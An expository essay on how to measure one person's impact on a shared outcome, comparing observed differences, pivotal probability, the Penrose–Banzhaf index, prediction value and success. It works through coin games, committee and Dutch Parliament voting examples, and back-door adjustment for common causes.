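# Agency and Correlation in Measuring an Individual's Impact on Shared Outcomes

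## Three coin games and the terms they need

An individual's impact on a shared outcome is the difference one person makes to a result common to a whole group, as when one voter takes part in an election or one engineer works on a joint design. Game theory, the study of voting power and the statistics of cause and effect all contain measures of this impact, and the measures sometimes differ. One measure is how well a person's action predicts the result. Another compares the actual result with what would have happened if that person alone had acted differently. The two measures are equal when the members of a group choose independently and decide by majority vote. They differ when a single chance event, such as a news report that everyone reads, influences many people at once. Each person's action then helps predict what the others did, and therefore the result, even if it did nothing to cause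 that result.

The problem arises even in a game with a single coin. A referee flips a fair coin and every player shouts the result. If the coin lands heads, everyone wins and receives a payoff of 1; if it lands tails, everyone receives 0. The payoff depends only on the coin, so one player, Ann, could shout the wrong word or keep quiet without changing who wins. But because she shouts the result, her expected payoff is 1 given that she shouts "heads" and 0 given that she shouts "tails". Comparing these two values would wrongly suggest that she has a strong reason to shout "heads".

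The game comes from a forum post by midco (2021), *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, which also contains the two other games below. It was published on 2 April 2021, eleven days after a companion piece by midco and TurnTrout (2021), *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, in which midco gives his name as Jacob Stavrianos. He describes the results in the IMPACT post as "essentially my own unreviewed work". The lack of review hardly matters for the games, because their arithmetic is easy to check. It matters more for IMPACT, the general measure he builds on them, which measures how far learning a variable's value shifts the expected outcome when the variable's direct causes are already known.

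### What an action predicts

Each player in a game chooses from a set of actions, here "heads" and "tails". The outcome, R, is the quantity common to all players on which we want to measure an individual's impact. In these games, it is the payoff that everyone receives. The referee's coin is a shared random variable, ω, which is a chance event that influences several players' actions, the outcome, or both.

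The other two games have no referee. In counting heads, each of n players flips their own fair coin, and everyone's payoff is the total number of heads. In parity, the players flip coins in the same way, but everyone wins 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 if it is even. Each player follows a mixed strategy, meaning a rule that picks actions at random with set probabilities, in this case half and half. midco deliberately chose players who make no attempt to win. Game theorists often consider only Nash equilibria, in which every player does as well as possible given what the others do, and this excludes clumsy or thoughtless play. He instead fixes an arbitrary set of strategies and computes the resulting payoffs.

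The figures of 1 and 0 for Ann's shouts are conditional expectations, which are averages over only the cases where a stated condition holds. The observed difference is the expected outcome given that a player did one thing minus the expected outcome given that the player did the other. For the referee's coin, it is 1 − 0 = 1, the largest possible value when the outcome is only a win or a loss.

In the counting-heads game, the n − 1 other players produce (n − 1)/2 heads on average, whatever Ann's coin shows. Her own coin adds 1 to the payoff if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the observed difference is 1 for a group of any size. With five players, for example, the expected payoff is 3 given heads and 2 given tails.

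Parity is easiest to see with two players, whose coins can land in four equally likely ways. The players win if one coin shows heads and the other tails, because the number of heads is then odd, and lose if the coins match. They win half the time when Ann has heads and half the time when she has tails, so the observed difference is 0. The same is true with more players, because the other players' coins show an odd number of heads exactly half the time.

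| Game | Outcome R | Expected R given heads | Expected R given tails | Observed difference | What reversing Ann's action alone would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting heads | Number of heads | (n − 1)/2 + 1 | (n − 1)/2 | 1 | Change the payoff by 1 |
| Parity (two or more players) | 1 if the number of heads is odd, otherwise 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Always reverse the result |
| Referee's coin | 1 if ω is heads, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Nothing |

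An observed difference is closely related to a correlation, but they are not the same number. Relating them requires variance and covariance. The variance of a quantity measures how widely it scatters, and is its average squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. Correlation is covariance divided by the square root of the product of the two variances, which puts it on a scale from −1 to 1. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004), a paper on elections, shows that the covariance between a vote and the result equals p(1 − p) times the observed difference, where p is the probability that the voter picks the first candidate. For a fair coin, p(1 − p) is a quarter. The paper calls the observed difference the voter's "effect", which is an unfortunate name because the difference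 need not be causal.

If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the correlation between Ann's action and the outcome is 1 for the referee's coin, 0 for parity, and 1/√n for counting heads. With a hundred players, the correlation in counting heads is only 0.1. Ann's coin still changes the payoff by one point, but the other ninety-nine coins make the total vary so much that knowing hers does little to predict it. A person's contribution can therefore be dependable but only weakly correlated with the outcome, even in an ordinary game.

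### What an action changes

Suppose someone turns over Ann's coin after all the coins have landed and leaves the others as they are. A player is pivotal if changing only that player's action would change the outcome. In the game that counts heads, Ann is always pivotal because turning over her coin adds or removes one head.

Ann is always pivotal in parity too, because one head more or less turns an odd number into an even one or the reverse. Computer scientists and probabilists treat such games as functions that turn a string of ones and zeros into a single one or zero, and parity is one of their stock examples. In their lecture notes, *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation*, Garban and Steif (2011) define the "influence" of an input as the probability that it is pivotal, and list parity among the extreme cases worth keeping in mind. Banakh and Michno (2026), in *Boolean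 PCSPs through the lens of Fourier Analysis*, state that every input to a parity function has influence 1, the highest possible. If everyone instead won whenever at least one coin showed heads, Ann would be pivotal only when all the others showed tails, which with ten players happens about once in 500 rounds.

In parity, then, Ann can always reverse the result, yet the observed difference is zero because the reversals run both ways. Her heads turns a loss into a win in half the rounds and a win into a loss in the other half, and she doesn't know which kind of round she is in. If she could see the other coins before setting her own, she could win every round for everybody. As midco observes, players who could coordinate would win easily, for instance by agreeing that one of them shows heads and the rest tails. He calls the game "Illusory Impact", which seems backwards, because the power to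 change the result is real but would not show up in a record of one player's coin and the results.

Statisticians know that the same pattern can mislead anyone who tries to infer causes from data. Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, describe two fair coins that determine a third variable by the parity rule, with some noise that occasionally flips the result. Each coin is a cause of the third variable but is statistically independent of it. The dependence shows only when all three are considered together. Without the noise, two heads and a win never occur in the same round, whereas they would occur together one time in eight if the three were unrelated. Marx and colleagues trace the first such example to Bernstein in 1927. Ramazi and Kalantari (2026), in *Structure Learning for Unfaithful Distributions*, report that PC, a widely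 used algorithm for discovering causes, can miss such relations, as can versions of it that rely on weaker assumptions.

The cancellation in the parity game is exact only because the coins are fair, but biased coins can still leave a difference too small to notice. Suppose the other player in the two-player game uses a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Ann now wins 40% of the time with heads and 60% with tails, an observed difference of −0.2, which a careful observer would notice. With ten other players using the same biased coin, the difference shrinks to (−0.2)¹⁰, about one ten-millionth, even though Ann remains pivotal in every round. Marx and colleagues cite results that fit this pattern: exact cancellations take up a vanishing share of the possible probabilities, but apparent ones occur surprisingly often in finite samples.

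The referee's coin is the opposite case, because Ann's shout has an observed difference of 1 but she is never pivotal. A person can therefore have agency over an outcome, meaning the capacity to change it by acting, without correlation with it, or correlation without agency. In the setting of Häggström and colleagues, the observed difference equals the probability of being pivotal if voters choose independently and an extra vote for a candidate never hurts that candidate. Parity violates the second condition, because one more head can lose the game, and the referee's coin violates independence.

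### The coin behind the shouts

Ann's shout and the payoff are correlated because both follow from ω, which philosophers would call their common cause. In a 1956 book, Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, some earlier event causes both, and that once we know whether the earlier event happened, knowing about one of the two doesn't help us predict the other. A standard example, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), is a falling barometer, which predicts a storm but doesn't affect the weather, since a drop in air pressure causes both. If the pressure drops and a broken barometer fails to register it, the storm is just as likely. Likewise, if the referee's coin lands heads and Ann mishears and shouts "tails", everyone still wins.

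Common causes seldom determine outcomes as rigidly as the referee's coin does. Reichenbach's own example was a touring theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.1 if it is not, so each is ill on 17% of nights and both are ill on 7.3%. The leading man's chance of being ill is therefore about 43% on nights when the leading lady is ill and 12% on nights when she is well. The observed difference is 0.31, although neither illness affects the other. A real but modest influence could produce the same difference, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from this number alone.

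In a game of incomplete information, each player has a type, which is the private information the player holds before choosing an action. In the standard version, which Stavrianos sets out, chance assigns the types, the players then choose independently, and each player's interim expected utility is the payoff to expect from an action given that player's own type. He presented Ann's 1 and 0 as interim expected utilities. TurnTrout, his co-author on the companion piece, objected in the comments that the definition gives a player no reason to shout "heads". midco replied that the players in these games have a constant type, which amounts to having no private information, and that the causal order of ω and the action looks switched, so that the shout appears to control the coin.

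The objection is a good one. Players who know nothing and choose independently could not all match the referee's coin. To match it they have to learn how it landed, and the result is then their type. A player who has learned that it landed heads expects a payoff of 1 whatever she shouts. The figures of 1 and 0 are still correct, but they describe the position of a bystander who hears the shout before learning how the coin fell and can use it as evidence of the result, not the options open to Ann. midco makes much the same point when he discusses the game in his post. He attributes the problem to agency, since the coin, not the player, picks the action, and he fixes it by computing the expected payoff separately for each value of ω.

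Voters in an election can have the same two numbers as Ann even though their votes decide the result. Häggström and colleagues imagine at least three voters who always vote alike, all for Alice with some probability and otherwise all for Bob, under simple majority rule. Each vote predicts the winner perfectly, so every observed difference is 1. No voter is ever pivotal, because one defector cannot overturn the majority formed by the rest. But if all the voters switched together, the other candidate would win. In the referee's game, the coin sets the payoff, which would stay the same even if all the players shouted the wrong word together.

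## Choosing whether to measure prediction, decisiveness or success

For the voters who always vote alike, the observed difference is 1 and the pivotal probability, which writers on voting also call decisiveness, is 0. Both numbers are correct, but the observed difference is useful for forecasting the result, while decisiveness measures a voter's power to change it. Many of these writers also use success, the probability that a voter gets the result he or she voted for. Voters who always vote alike always get that result, so their success is 1.

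### Independent voters

Suppose a committee of five decides by simple majority, and each member votes yes or no by flipping a fair coin. One member, Beth, is pivotal when the other four split two against two. That happens in 6 of the 16 ways they can vote, so her pivotal probability is 3/8. If she votes yes, the bill passes when at least two of the others vote yes, which has probability 11/16. If she votes no, it passes when at least three of them vote yes, which has probability 5/16. The observed difference is therefore 6/16, or 3/8 again, and her success is 11/16.

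The two values of 3/8 match because the votes are independent and the rule is monotone, meaning that an extra yes never defeats a bill. When the other four split evenly, Beth's yes passes the bill and her no defeats it. Otherwise her vote makes no difference. Because the votes are independent, the chance of each possible split among the other four is the same whether she votes yes or no, so the gap between the two expected results equals the probability of an even split.

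The Penrose–Banzhaf index is a voter's probability of being pivotal when everyone votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no. Bovens and Beisbart (2007) call these two assumptions the Bernoulli model. Lionel Penrose proposed the index in 1946, and John Banzhaf proposed it again in 1965. It depends only on the voting rule, so Beth's stays at 3/8 whether her colleagues tend to vote with her or against her. The index therefore suits someone who is designing a constitution and doesn't know, or prefers to ignore, what the future members will want.

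In *Discussion topic*, a short note for a workshop on voting power, Machover (2007) gives a reason for calling this number power when a voter is independent. The chance that a bill passes then rises linearly with the voter's chance of voting yes, and the slope is the pivotal probability. If Beth became ten percentage points more likely to vote yes, bills would become 3.75 points more likely to pass.

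Penrose started with success and derived the pivotal probability from it. For an independent voter who votes yes half the time, the pivotal probability is twice the probability of success, minus one. For Beth, this gives 2 × 11/16 − 1 = 3/8. This identity encouraged later writers to treat success and decisiveness as the same quantity on two scales. *Success versus decisiveness* (2004), a paper on voting rules for the European Union's Council of Ministers, quotes Pradeep Dubey and Lloyd Shapley's remark that a well-known index of success was "nothing but the Banzhaf index in disguise". It then proves that the identity holds for every voter under every rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely.

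A short calculation shows what happens to success when votes are correlated. Let p be the probability that a voter votes yes, r the probability that the bill passes and D the observed difference. Then

success = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) + 2p(1 − p)D.

The first two terms together give the probability that the vote and the result would match if they were independent. The last term is twice their covariance, by the identity of Häggström and colleagues. For a voter who votes yes half the time, the formula reduces to (1 + D)/2, however strongly votes are correlated. When votes are correlated, Penrose's identity fails for such a voter only because the pivotal probability no longer equals D.

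The first two terms matter when votes are lopsided, because people can then have high success simply because they want what usually happens. For example, a member who approves 90% of bills, in a body that passes 90% of them, gets the desired result 82% of the time even if the member's votes and the outcomes are unrelated.

### Success, decisiveness and luck

In "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980), the political theorist Brian Barry proposed that success is decisiveness plus luck. Lukes and Haglund quote his definitions in *Power and Luck* (2005). Luck is a person's chance of getting the desired result without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying adds to that chance. Barry used "power" only for how much opposition a person could overcome. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, on this view that makes Mexico luckier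 than Costa Rica, but not more powerful.

Annick Laruelle and Federico Valenciano defined the split precisely for any voting rule and any probabilities. The version in *Success versus decisiveness* defines luck as the probability that a voter votes for the eventual result and the vote is not crucial to it, and decisiveness as the probability that the voter votes for the result and the vote is crucial. Under a monotone rule, a pivotal voter always gets the result he or she votes for, so decisiveness in this sense equals the probability of being pivotal. Beth's success of 11/16 consists of 6/16 decisiveness and 5/16 luck.

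Barry's wording leads to a different division. If Beth had no vote, the result would still match her wishes half the time, so her luck would be 8/16 and trying would add only 3/16. The two divisions differ because, when the others split evenly, the result would have gone Beth's way half the time without her. Van den Brink and Steffen (2012), in *On the Measurement of Success and Satisfaction*, object that what Laruelle and Valenciano call luck is not what Barry meant by it. They also find Barry inconsistent, because later in his essay he equates decisiveness with being critical to the result.

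van den Brink and Steffen therefore separate "action luck", which is voting for a result that would have happened anyway, from "brute good luck", which is getting what one wanted without acting at all. When everybody votes at once, everybody acts and brute good luck cannot arise. It can arise in a chain of command. Suppose a proposal must pass three officials in turn, any of whom can reject it, and each independently favours half of all proposals. Only a quarter of proposals reach the official at the top, who decides the fate of every one of them. But the top official gets the desired outcome for five-eighths of all proposals, because half of those that the junior officials reject are ones the top official would have rejected too. A record of actions would miss these cases, which make up three-eighths of the total. To judge satisfaction in such an organisation, we need to know what people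 wanted as well as what they did.

Even when everyone votes, a voter's probability of success can depend heavily on which side they take. If Beth's committee required unanimity, a member voting yes would get the bill with probability 1/16, while a member voting no would always block it. The probability of being pivotal is 1/16 either way. *Success versus decisiveness* uses this contrast to argue that decisiveness is a poor guide to what governments care about in the Council of Ministers, where an important worry for each government is that the others might impose a measure it opposes. The probabilities of success given a yes vote and given a no vote are equal under every possible rule only if the voters are always unanimous.

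Correlation between votes tends to raise success and lower decisiveness. Klößner and Schmidtchen (2013), in *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters*, study voters who form their preferences independently but all compare the same proposal with the same status quo. Their votes are correlated because some proposals appeal to most people and others to very few. This makes large majorities more common and close votes rarer, so voters typically have more success and luck but less decisiveness. Even a voter with no power gets the desired result more than half the time.

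When votes are correlated, a member can often succeed while rarely being decisive. Suppose half of all bills are attractive and half are unattractive, and each member of a five-person committee independently votes yes with probability 0.9 on an attractive bill and 0.1 on an unattractive one. Under majority rule, a member is pivotal on just under 5% of bills but gets the desired result on 90%. An outsider who has no vote but favors each kind of bill with the same probabilities gets the desired result on 89%, so having a vote adds less than one percentage point to a member's success rate.

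"Luck" fairly describes the outsider's position in this example, but the word can also hide a cause. Lukes and Haglund make this criticism of Keith Dowding, who developed Barry's idea and described capitalists as "systematically lucky" because they get much of what they want from governments without acting. Lukes and Haglund reply that politicians' chances of re-election depend heavily on what businesses do, so businesses constrain politicians just by carrying on as usual. If we counted only votes in parliament, a business group whose wishes politicians anticipate would have luck and no decisiveness, like the outsider whom nobody has heard of.

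### Followers and persuaders

Häggström and colleagues describe the same difficulty for the observed difference. They imagine a voter who can never be pivotal and always votes for the candidate ahead in the polls, and a committee observer who has no right to vote but is likely to win the members over. Both have a pivotal probability of zero and may have a large observed difference, yet in ordinary English we would call only the observer influential. Häggström and colleagues conclude that there is "genuine" uncertainty in reading the observed difference as influence.

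Negative values have the same ambiguity. Someone who always votes for the underdog in the polls has a negative observed difference, even if they change nothing. A committee member who antagonises colleagues may also have a negative observed difference, but may be changing how those colleagues vote.

We can separate these pairs by asking about an intervention, but not by learning more about how often votes and results coincide. The interventional difference is the change in the expected outcome if someone set a person's action from outside and left its causes as they were. Making the poll-follower support the other candidate would change nothing. Getting the observer to argue for the other side would often change the committee's decision. The observer's relevant action is the argument made before the vote, which a pivotal probability based only on final votes does not include.

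The ambiguity does not matter for forecasting, and the observed difference can be used to bound the probability that a majority is wrong. By Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, if voters are independent and each has the same better-than-even chance of choosing the better of two candidates, a large enough electorate will almost certainly elect that candidate by majority. Häggström and colleagues prove a version for correlated votes. If each voter chooses the better candidate with probability p and no voter's observed difference exceeds δ, the majority is wrong with probability at most δp(1 − p)/(p − 1/2), which is 12% when p = 0.6 and δ = 0.05.

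Small pivotal probabilities give no such assurance. When everyone votes the same way, every pivotal probability is zero, but with p = 0.6 the electorate still picks the worse candidate 40% of the time. However, the version for correlated votes applies only to majority rules, including those that give some voters more weight than others.

### The case for prediction

*The Prediction Value* (Koster, Kurz and colleagues, 2013) goes further and proposes the observed difference as a measure of a player's importance. This is the difference between the average result when the player votes one way and the average result when the player votes the other way. Older measures instead calculate how much changing the player's vote would change the result for each combination of the other players' votes, then take the expected value of those changes.

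Their main motivation is an example from *Discussion topic*. Five people decide by simple majority. The 20 combinations with exactly two or three yes votes never occur, and the other 12 each occur with probability 1/12. A voter is pivotal only when the other four split evenly, which would result in two or three yes votes in total, so each voter's probability of being pivotal is 0. Machover thought it "absurd" to conclude that these voters have no influence over the outcome.

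The prediction value can be computed by counting. A given voter votes yes in six of the possible combinations, either alone, with all but one of the others, or with everyone. The bill passes in five of these six. By symmetry, it passes in one of the six combinations in which that voter votes no. The prediction value is therefore 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 for every voter. Success is 5/6, all of which is luck in Laruelle and Valenciano's terms.

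Koster and colleagues argue that measures based on a single player's change treat that player's decision as independent of the others' decisions, even though the probabilities show that they are related. In one of their examples, a bill in a three-member assembly needs the support of voter 3 and at least one other member, and voters 2 and 3 always vote against each other. When only voter 2 supports a bill, the usual calculation counts voter 3 as pivotal because adding voter 3's support would pass it, even though voters 2 and 3 never vote together.

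This is a good objection if voter 2 opposes whatever voter 3 supports. If voter 3 switched sides, voter 2 would switch as well and the bill would still fail. But the two may instead have opposite interests, in which case voter 2 would keep supporting the bill and voter 3 could pass it. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them whether the pivotal calculation is wrong.

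Koster and colleagues show that the prediction value is the only measure that meets four conditions. It must be linear in the payoffs. If we leave out a player, such as a lobbyist, and adjust the probabilities to match, the remaining players' values must stay the same. A sole player with full control must receive 1. In a game with a dictator and one other player, the other player's value must be the dictator's chance of voting yes when the other player does, minus that chance when the other player doesn't. This last condition gives 1 to someone who has no say but always agrees with the dictator. Anyone who thinks that importance requires making a difference will reject that condition, so the theorem doesn't settle which measure to use. The Shapley value, which averages what a player adds over all orders of joining, gives that person 0. With three or more players, no single set of probabilities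 makes the prediction value equal the Shapley value in every game.

Koster and colleagues address the charge that they confuse correlation with causation. They consider a player with no voting weight whose decision always matches everyone else's. The others may follow this player as a guru, everyone may follow somebody else, or they may all talk until they agree on whatever most of them favoured at the start. The prediction value is 1 in all these cases. Koster and colleagues regard this "more as a feature than a flaw", because knowing the player's decision always reveals the result.

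That is a fair defence of a forecasting tool. For influence, they suggest measuring how well a player's inclination before any discussion predicts the result. With five people whose inclinations are independent and evenly balanced, this gives 1 for the guru, 0 for someone who merely follows another person, and 3/8 for each participant in the discussion. The suggestion works because independent inclinations have no common cause. If everyone had read the same news report before forming an opinion, one person's inclination would again predict the others' without influencing them.

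### Parties in the Dutch Parliament

Koster and colleagues applied the measure to the Dutch Parliament from 2008 to 2010, using records of 2,720 votes in which parties voted as blocks. Eleven parties held the 150 seats, and the three governing parties held 80 of them. The governing parties did not always vote together, and smaller opposition parties often supported some of them.

A party's prediction value reflects both the effect of its own seats and the association between its vote and the other parties' votes. Subtracting its pivotal probability, calculated only for occasions when it voted yes, removes the effect of its seats. The remainder is how much more often the other parties' votes would have been enough to pass a bill when this party supported it than when it opposed it. The table applies the subtraction to six of the parties.

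| Party | Seats | Penrose–Banzhaf index | Pivotal probability when voting yes | Prediction value | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA (Christian Democrats, in government) | 41 | 0.597 | 0.665 | 0.782 | 0.117 |
| PvdA (Labour, in government) | 33 | 0.398 | 0.283 | 0.330 | 0.047 |
| SP (Socialists) | 25 | 0.306 | 0.235 | 0.217 | −0.018 |
| PVV (Party for Freedom) | 9 | 0.120 | 0.074 | 0.369 | 0.295 |
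| GL (GreenLeft) | 7 | 0.089 | 0.051 | 0.468 | 0.417 |
| Verdonk | 1 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 0.217 | 0.216 |

GreenLeft had only seven seats and was in opposition, but its vote predicted results better than that of any party except the CDA, probably because the two often agreed. The correlation between their votes was 0.48, compared with 0.24 between the CDA and Labour, the CDA's main partner in government. GreenLeft's seats were decisive on only about 5% of bills. Knowing how GreenLeft would vote was useful to a forecaster, but a lobbyist who could change one party's vote would have achieved far more by changing the CDA's.

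The Socialists and Verdonk, a right-wing party with one seat, have the same prediction value because their recorded votes were identical. The Socialists' value comes entirely from their own seats, while almost none of Verdonk's comes from its single seat. Koster and colleagues presume that the two parties had different reasons for voting the same way, but perfect agreement between parties from opposite wings is surprising over so many votes, and an error in the data seems possible. Koster and colleagues also pooled votes on all subjects and treated every vote as equally important, so the figures demonstrate the method more than they describe Dutch politics.

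### Whether a zero for everyone is a mistake

The argument for replacing the pivotal probability depends on zero being the wrong answer in Machover's example. In every combination that can occur, the winning side wins four to one or five to none. A side with four votes would still win three to two if one of its members switched, so bribing a single voter would never change a result. Zero accurately describes what each vote did, given how the others voted.

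It sounds absurd partly because these five people still have an equal say under the rules. Each has a Penrose–Banzhaf index of 3/8, as do Beth and her colleagues. That index describes the opportunities the rule would create if the voters were independent, so their actual behaviour doesn't reduce it. It also sounds absurd because the voters together completely determine the result, so it seems that each of them must have some of this power.

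Beisbart (2007), in *Measuring Influence under Probability Models with Dependent Votes*, accepts that in one sense the voters have no power and then measures what they could do in groups. A group is critical if its members could have changed the result by voting differently. In Machover's example, any given pair of voters is critical half the time. For instance, when only one person votes yes, two of the others could pass the bill by also voting yes.

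Beisbart asks how often an individual voter belongs to at least one critical group of a given size. In the example, the probability is 0 for a group of one, 2/3 for a group of two and 1 for a group of three. These figures relate to how many others a voter who dislikes the result would have to persuade to reverse it, but they don't measure how easy the persuasion would be.

We can test whether the prediction value measures the missing influence by adding a bystander who has no vote but always announces the same opinion as the first voter. The bystander's prediction value is 2/3, the same as each voter's. The prediction value therefore doesn't answer the complaint against zero, if that complaint is that real voters must have more influence than people who merely watch. Beisbart's approach separates the two, because two-thirds of the time a voter can reverse the result with one ally, while the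 bystander never can. His figures for larger groups are less convincing, because a bystander belongs to a critical group of three whenever two voters could have changed the result on their own.

Success doesn't measure influence either. *Discussion topic* points out that a powerless voter may happen to share a dictator's preferences, and would then have similar success without having similar influence. Machover suspected that the usual idea of power is "too individualistic" when votes are correlated, which is a better diagnosis than blaming the formula. With his notion of partial efficacy, the philosopher Arash Abizadeh also tries to give a voter credit for a result that did not depend on that vote alone.

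No single vote changes a result in Machover's example because close votes never happen, but the probabilities don't show why they never happen. If the five people settle their closest disagreements in discussion, some of them may be changing others' minds before the vote, and a score of zero based on final votes misses that influence. If the bills are so good or so bad that nearly everyone agrees, nobody has that influence.

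The appropriate quantity therefore depends on what we want to know. The table gives its value for each voter in Machover's example.

| Purpose | Quantity | Value | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the result from one person's vote | Observed difference (prediction value) | 2/3 | The same for a voter and for a bystander who always agrees with that voter |
| Assigning power to a single vote, given how people behave | Pivotal probability | 0 | Excludes persuasion before the vote and changes that need several people |
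| Assigning power under a rule, before anything is known about the voters | Penrose–Banzhaf index | 3/8 | Assumes independent, evenly balanced votes |
| Judging satisfaction with results | Success | 5/6 | Includes luck, and counts votes instead of wishes |

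## Conditioning on the shared random variable

The most reliable way to find the interventional difference is an experiment that assigns a person's action at random, so that it no longer depends on the events that also affect the outcome, and compares the average results. People rarely let their votes or their effort at work be assigned at random, so we usually have only records of what they chose to do. The standard method is then to compare the two actions among cases where the shared event turned out the same way, and average these comparisons.

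In this example, a worker either makes a special effort each year (a = 1) or doesn't (a = 0). The shared variable ω is a fair coin that makes the year good (ω = 1) or bad (ω = 0) for the whole trade. The worker can usually tell which kind of year it is and works harder in good ones, so a = ω with probability 0.9. The team's result is R = 6ω + 2a, so a good year adds 6 whether or not the worker makes the effort, and effort adds 2 in any year. On average, 1,000 records from such teams would look as follows.

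| Year | Effort | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | 450 | 8 |
| Good | No | 50 | 6 |
| Bad | Yes | 50 | 2 |
| Bad | No | 450 | 0 |

The average result is 7.4 with effort and 0.6 without, an observed difference of 6.8. Effort accounts for only 2 of this. The other 4.8 arises because 90% of the years with effort were good, compared with 10% of the years without it, and 6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4.8.

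### From the diagram to the formula

*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) begins with a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. In the example, arrows run from the year to effort, from the year to the result, and from effort to the result. The missing arrows matter most, because each one is a claim that one variable has no direct effect on another. This diagram has no arrow from effort to the year, because one worker can't cause a boom. It also has no other variable with arrows to both effort and the result.

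Next, we find the common causes of the action and the outcome. Here the only one is the year. We then compare the two actions within each kind of year. In good years the result is 8 with effort and 6 without, and in bad years it is 2 with effort and 0 without, so the difference is 2 in both. Finally, we average these differences, weighting each by how often that kind of year occurs, and find that effort adds 2 on average.

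In symbols,

interventional difference = Σ P(ω) × [E(R | a = 1, ω) − E(R | a = 0, ω)],

where the sum runs over the values of ω, and E(R | a, ω) is the average result for that action in that kind of year. This is back-door adjustment. The name refers to the misleading part of the association, which reaches the action through an arrow that points into it, as if by the back door.

The weights make no difference in this example, but they would if effort mattered more in some years than in others. Suppose effort added 3 in good years and 1 in bad ones. The formula would still give 2, because half of all years are good. If we instead weighted by the years in which the worker actually tried, 90% of which were good, we would get 2.8. That figure is also useful, as the average contribution of the effort the worker made, but the change we should expect from setting the worker's effort in a year picked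 at random is 2.

Back-door adjustment works because it weights each kind of year by how often it occurs overall, rather than by how often it occurs with or without effort. For years with effort, this changes the average from 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. For years without effort, it changes the average from 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.6 to 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3. The interventional difference is 5 − 3 = 2.

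The overall mix of years is the right one to use because intervening on effort doesn't change it. In Pearl's account, a separate mechanism determines each variable from its direct causes and some independent noise. The probability of any complete record is therefore the product of three factors: the probability of that kind of year, the probability of that effort in such a year, and the probability of that result given both. Setting the effort from outside replaces only the mechanism for effort, so good years remain as common as before and the result still depends on the year and the effort in the same way. Deleting the factor for effort and summing over the two kinds of year gives the formula. Pearl credits Strotz and Wold (1960) with the idea of representing an intervention by "wiping out" an equation.

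This argument depends on the diagram being correct. Suppose some teams had a gifted manager who both persuaded the worker to try and won extra business directly. Within good years, teams whose worker tried would have gifted managers more often, so the difference would exceed 2. More records would make the formula's estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Pearl acknowledges that his method tests only whether a set of causal assumptions is sufficient to calculate an effect, and that people who know the subject must judge whether the assumptions are true. The formula also needs some records of both actions in each kind of year.

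### Common causes that nobody recorded

We don't always need to observe the common cause. Suppose the worker's only information about the year is the firm's sales forecast, and the forecast affects the result only through the worker's effort. Then, among years with the same forecast, effort gives no further information about whether the year was good, so comparing effort with no effort gives 2 again, even if the forecast is unreliable.

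We can also break the connection between the year and the team's result. If the year affected the result only through the number of orders that customers placed, and effort had no influence on orders, we could compare years with equal orders without also adjusting for the year. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) gives both arrangements as cases where adjusting for a variable removes the bias even though the variable is not itself a common cause.

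Pearl's general rule covers all these cases. A path is any chain of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point, and a back-door path is one that starts with an arrow into the action. A set of variables is suitable for adjustment if it contains no consequence of the action and blocks every back-door path to the outcome. Conditioning on a common cause or on an intermediate step, such as the forecast, blocks a path that runs through it. A variable where two arrows on a path meet head to head blocks that path unless we condition on the variable or on one of its consequences.

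Some problems can be solved even though this rule can't handle them. Pearl's opening example, which he credits to the statistician William Cochran, concerns farmers who fumigate some of their fields against eelworms, a pest that reduces oat yields. The farmers insist on choosing the plots themselves, and their choices depend on last year's eelworm population, which nobody measured. In Pearl's diagram, laboratory counts of this year's eelworms before treatment, after treatment and at the end of the season are enough to calculate the total effect of fumigation on the yield, though by a longer formula. This would be impossible if an unmeasured factor affected both the end-of-season eelworms and the yield.

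### A partly accurate record of the year

Often the best available record of the shared variable contains mistakes. Suppose that nobody recorded whether each year was good, but a trade newspaper, which the worker never read, published a verdict that was right with probability 0.8, and its mistakes were independent of the worker's effort. The exact results of 0, 2, 6 and 8 would reveal whether the year was good to anyone who knew the effort, so suppose too that they include random noise that averages zero, which leaves all the averages unchanged.

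Among years when the newspaper's verdict is "good", the average result is 7.84 with effort and 1.85 without, a difference of 5.99. Among years when it is "bad", the averages are 6.15 and 0.16, and the difference is again 5.99. Adjusting for the verdict, which is right four times out of five, therefore lowers the figure only from 6.8 to 5.99 and leaves 83% of the error in place.

Adjusting for the newspaper's report changes little because the worker's effort is a better guide to the year than the newspaper is. On average, the newspaper reports a good year and the worker makes no effort in 130 of the thousand records, and the year was actually good in only 40 of those. The newspaper reports a good year and the worker tries in another 370, of which 360 were good. The adjusted comparison between effort and no effort is therefore still largely a comparison between good years and bad ones. The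 next table gives the adjusted figure for newspapers of different accuracy.

| Probability that the verdict is right | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 6.80 |
| 0.8 | 5.99 |
| 0.9 | 4.93 |
| 0.95 | 3.89 |
| 0.99 | 2.49 |
| 1 | 2.00 |

When we adjust for a variable, its place in the diagram can matter more than its accuracy. Adjusting for a newspaper verdict that is right 95% of the time still gives a figure nearly double the true one. Adjusting for the sales forecast would remove the whole error even if the forecast were much less accurate, because the worker acted on the forecast and never saw the newspaper.

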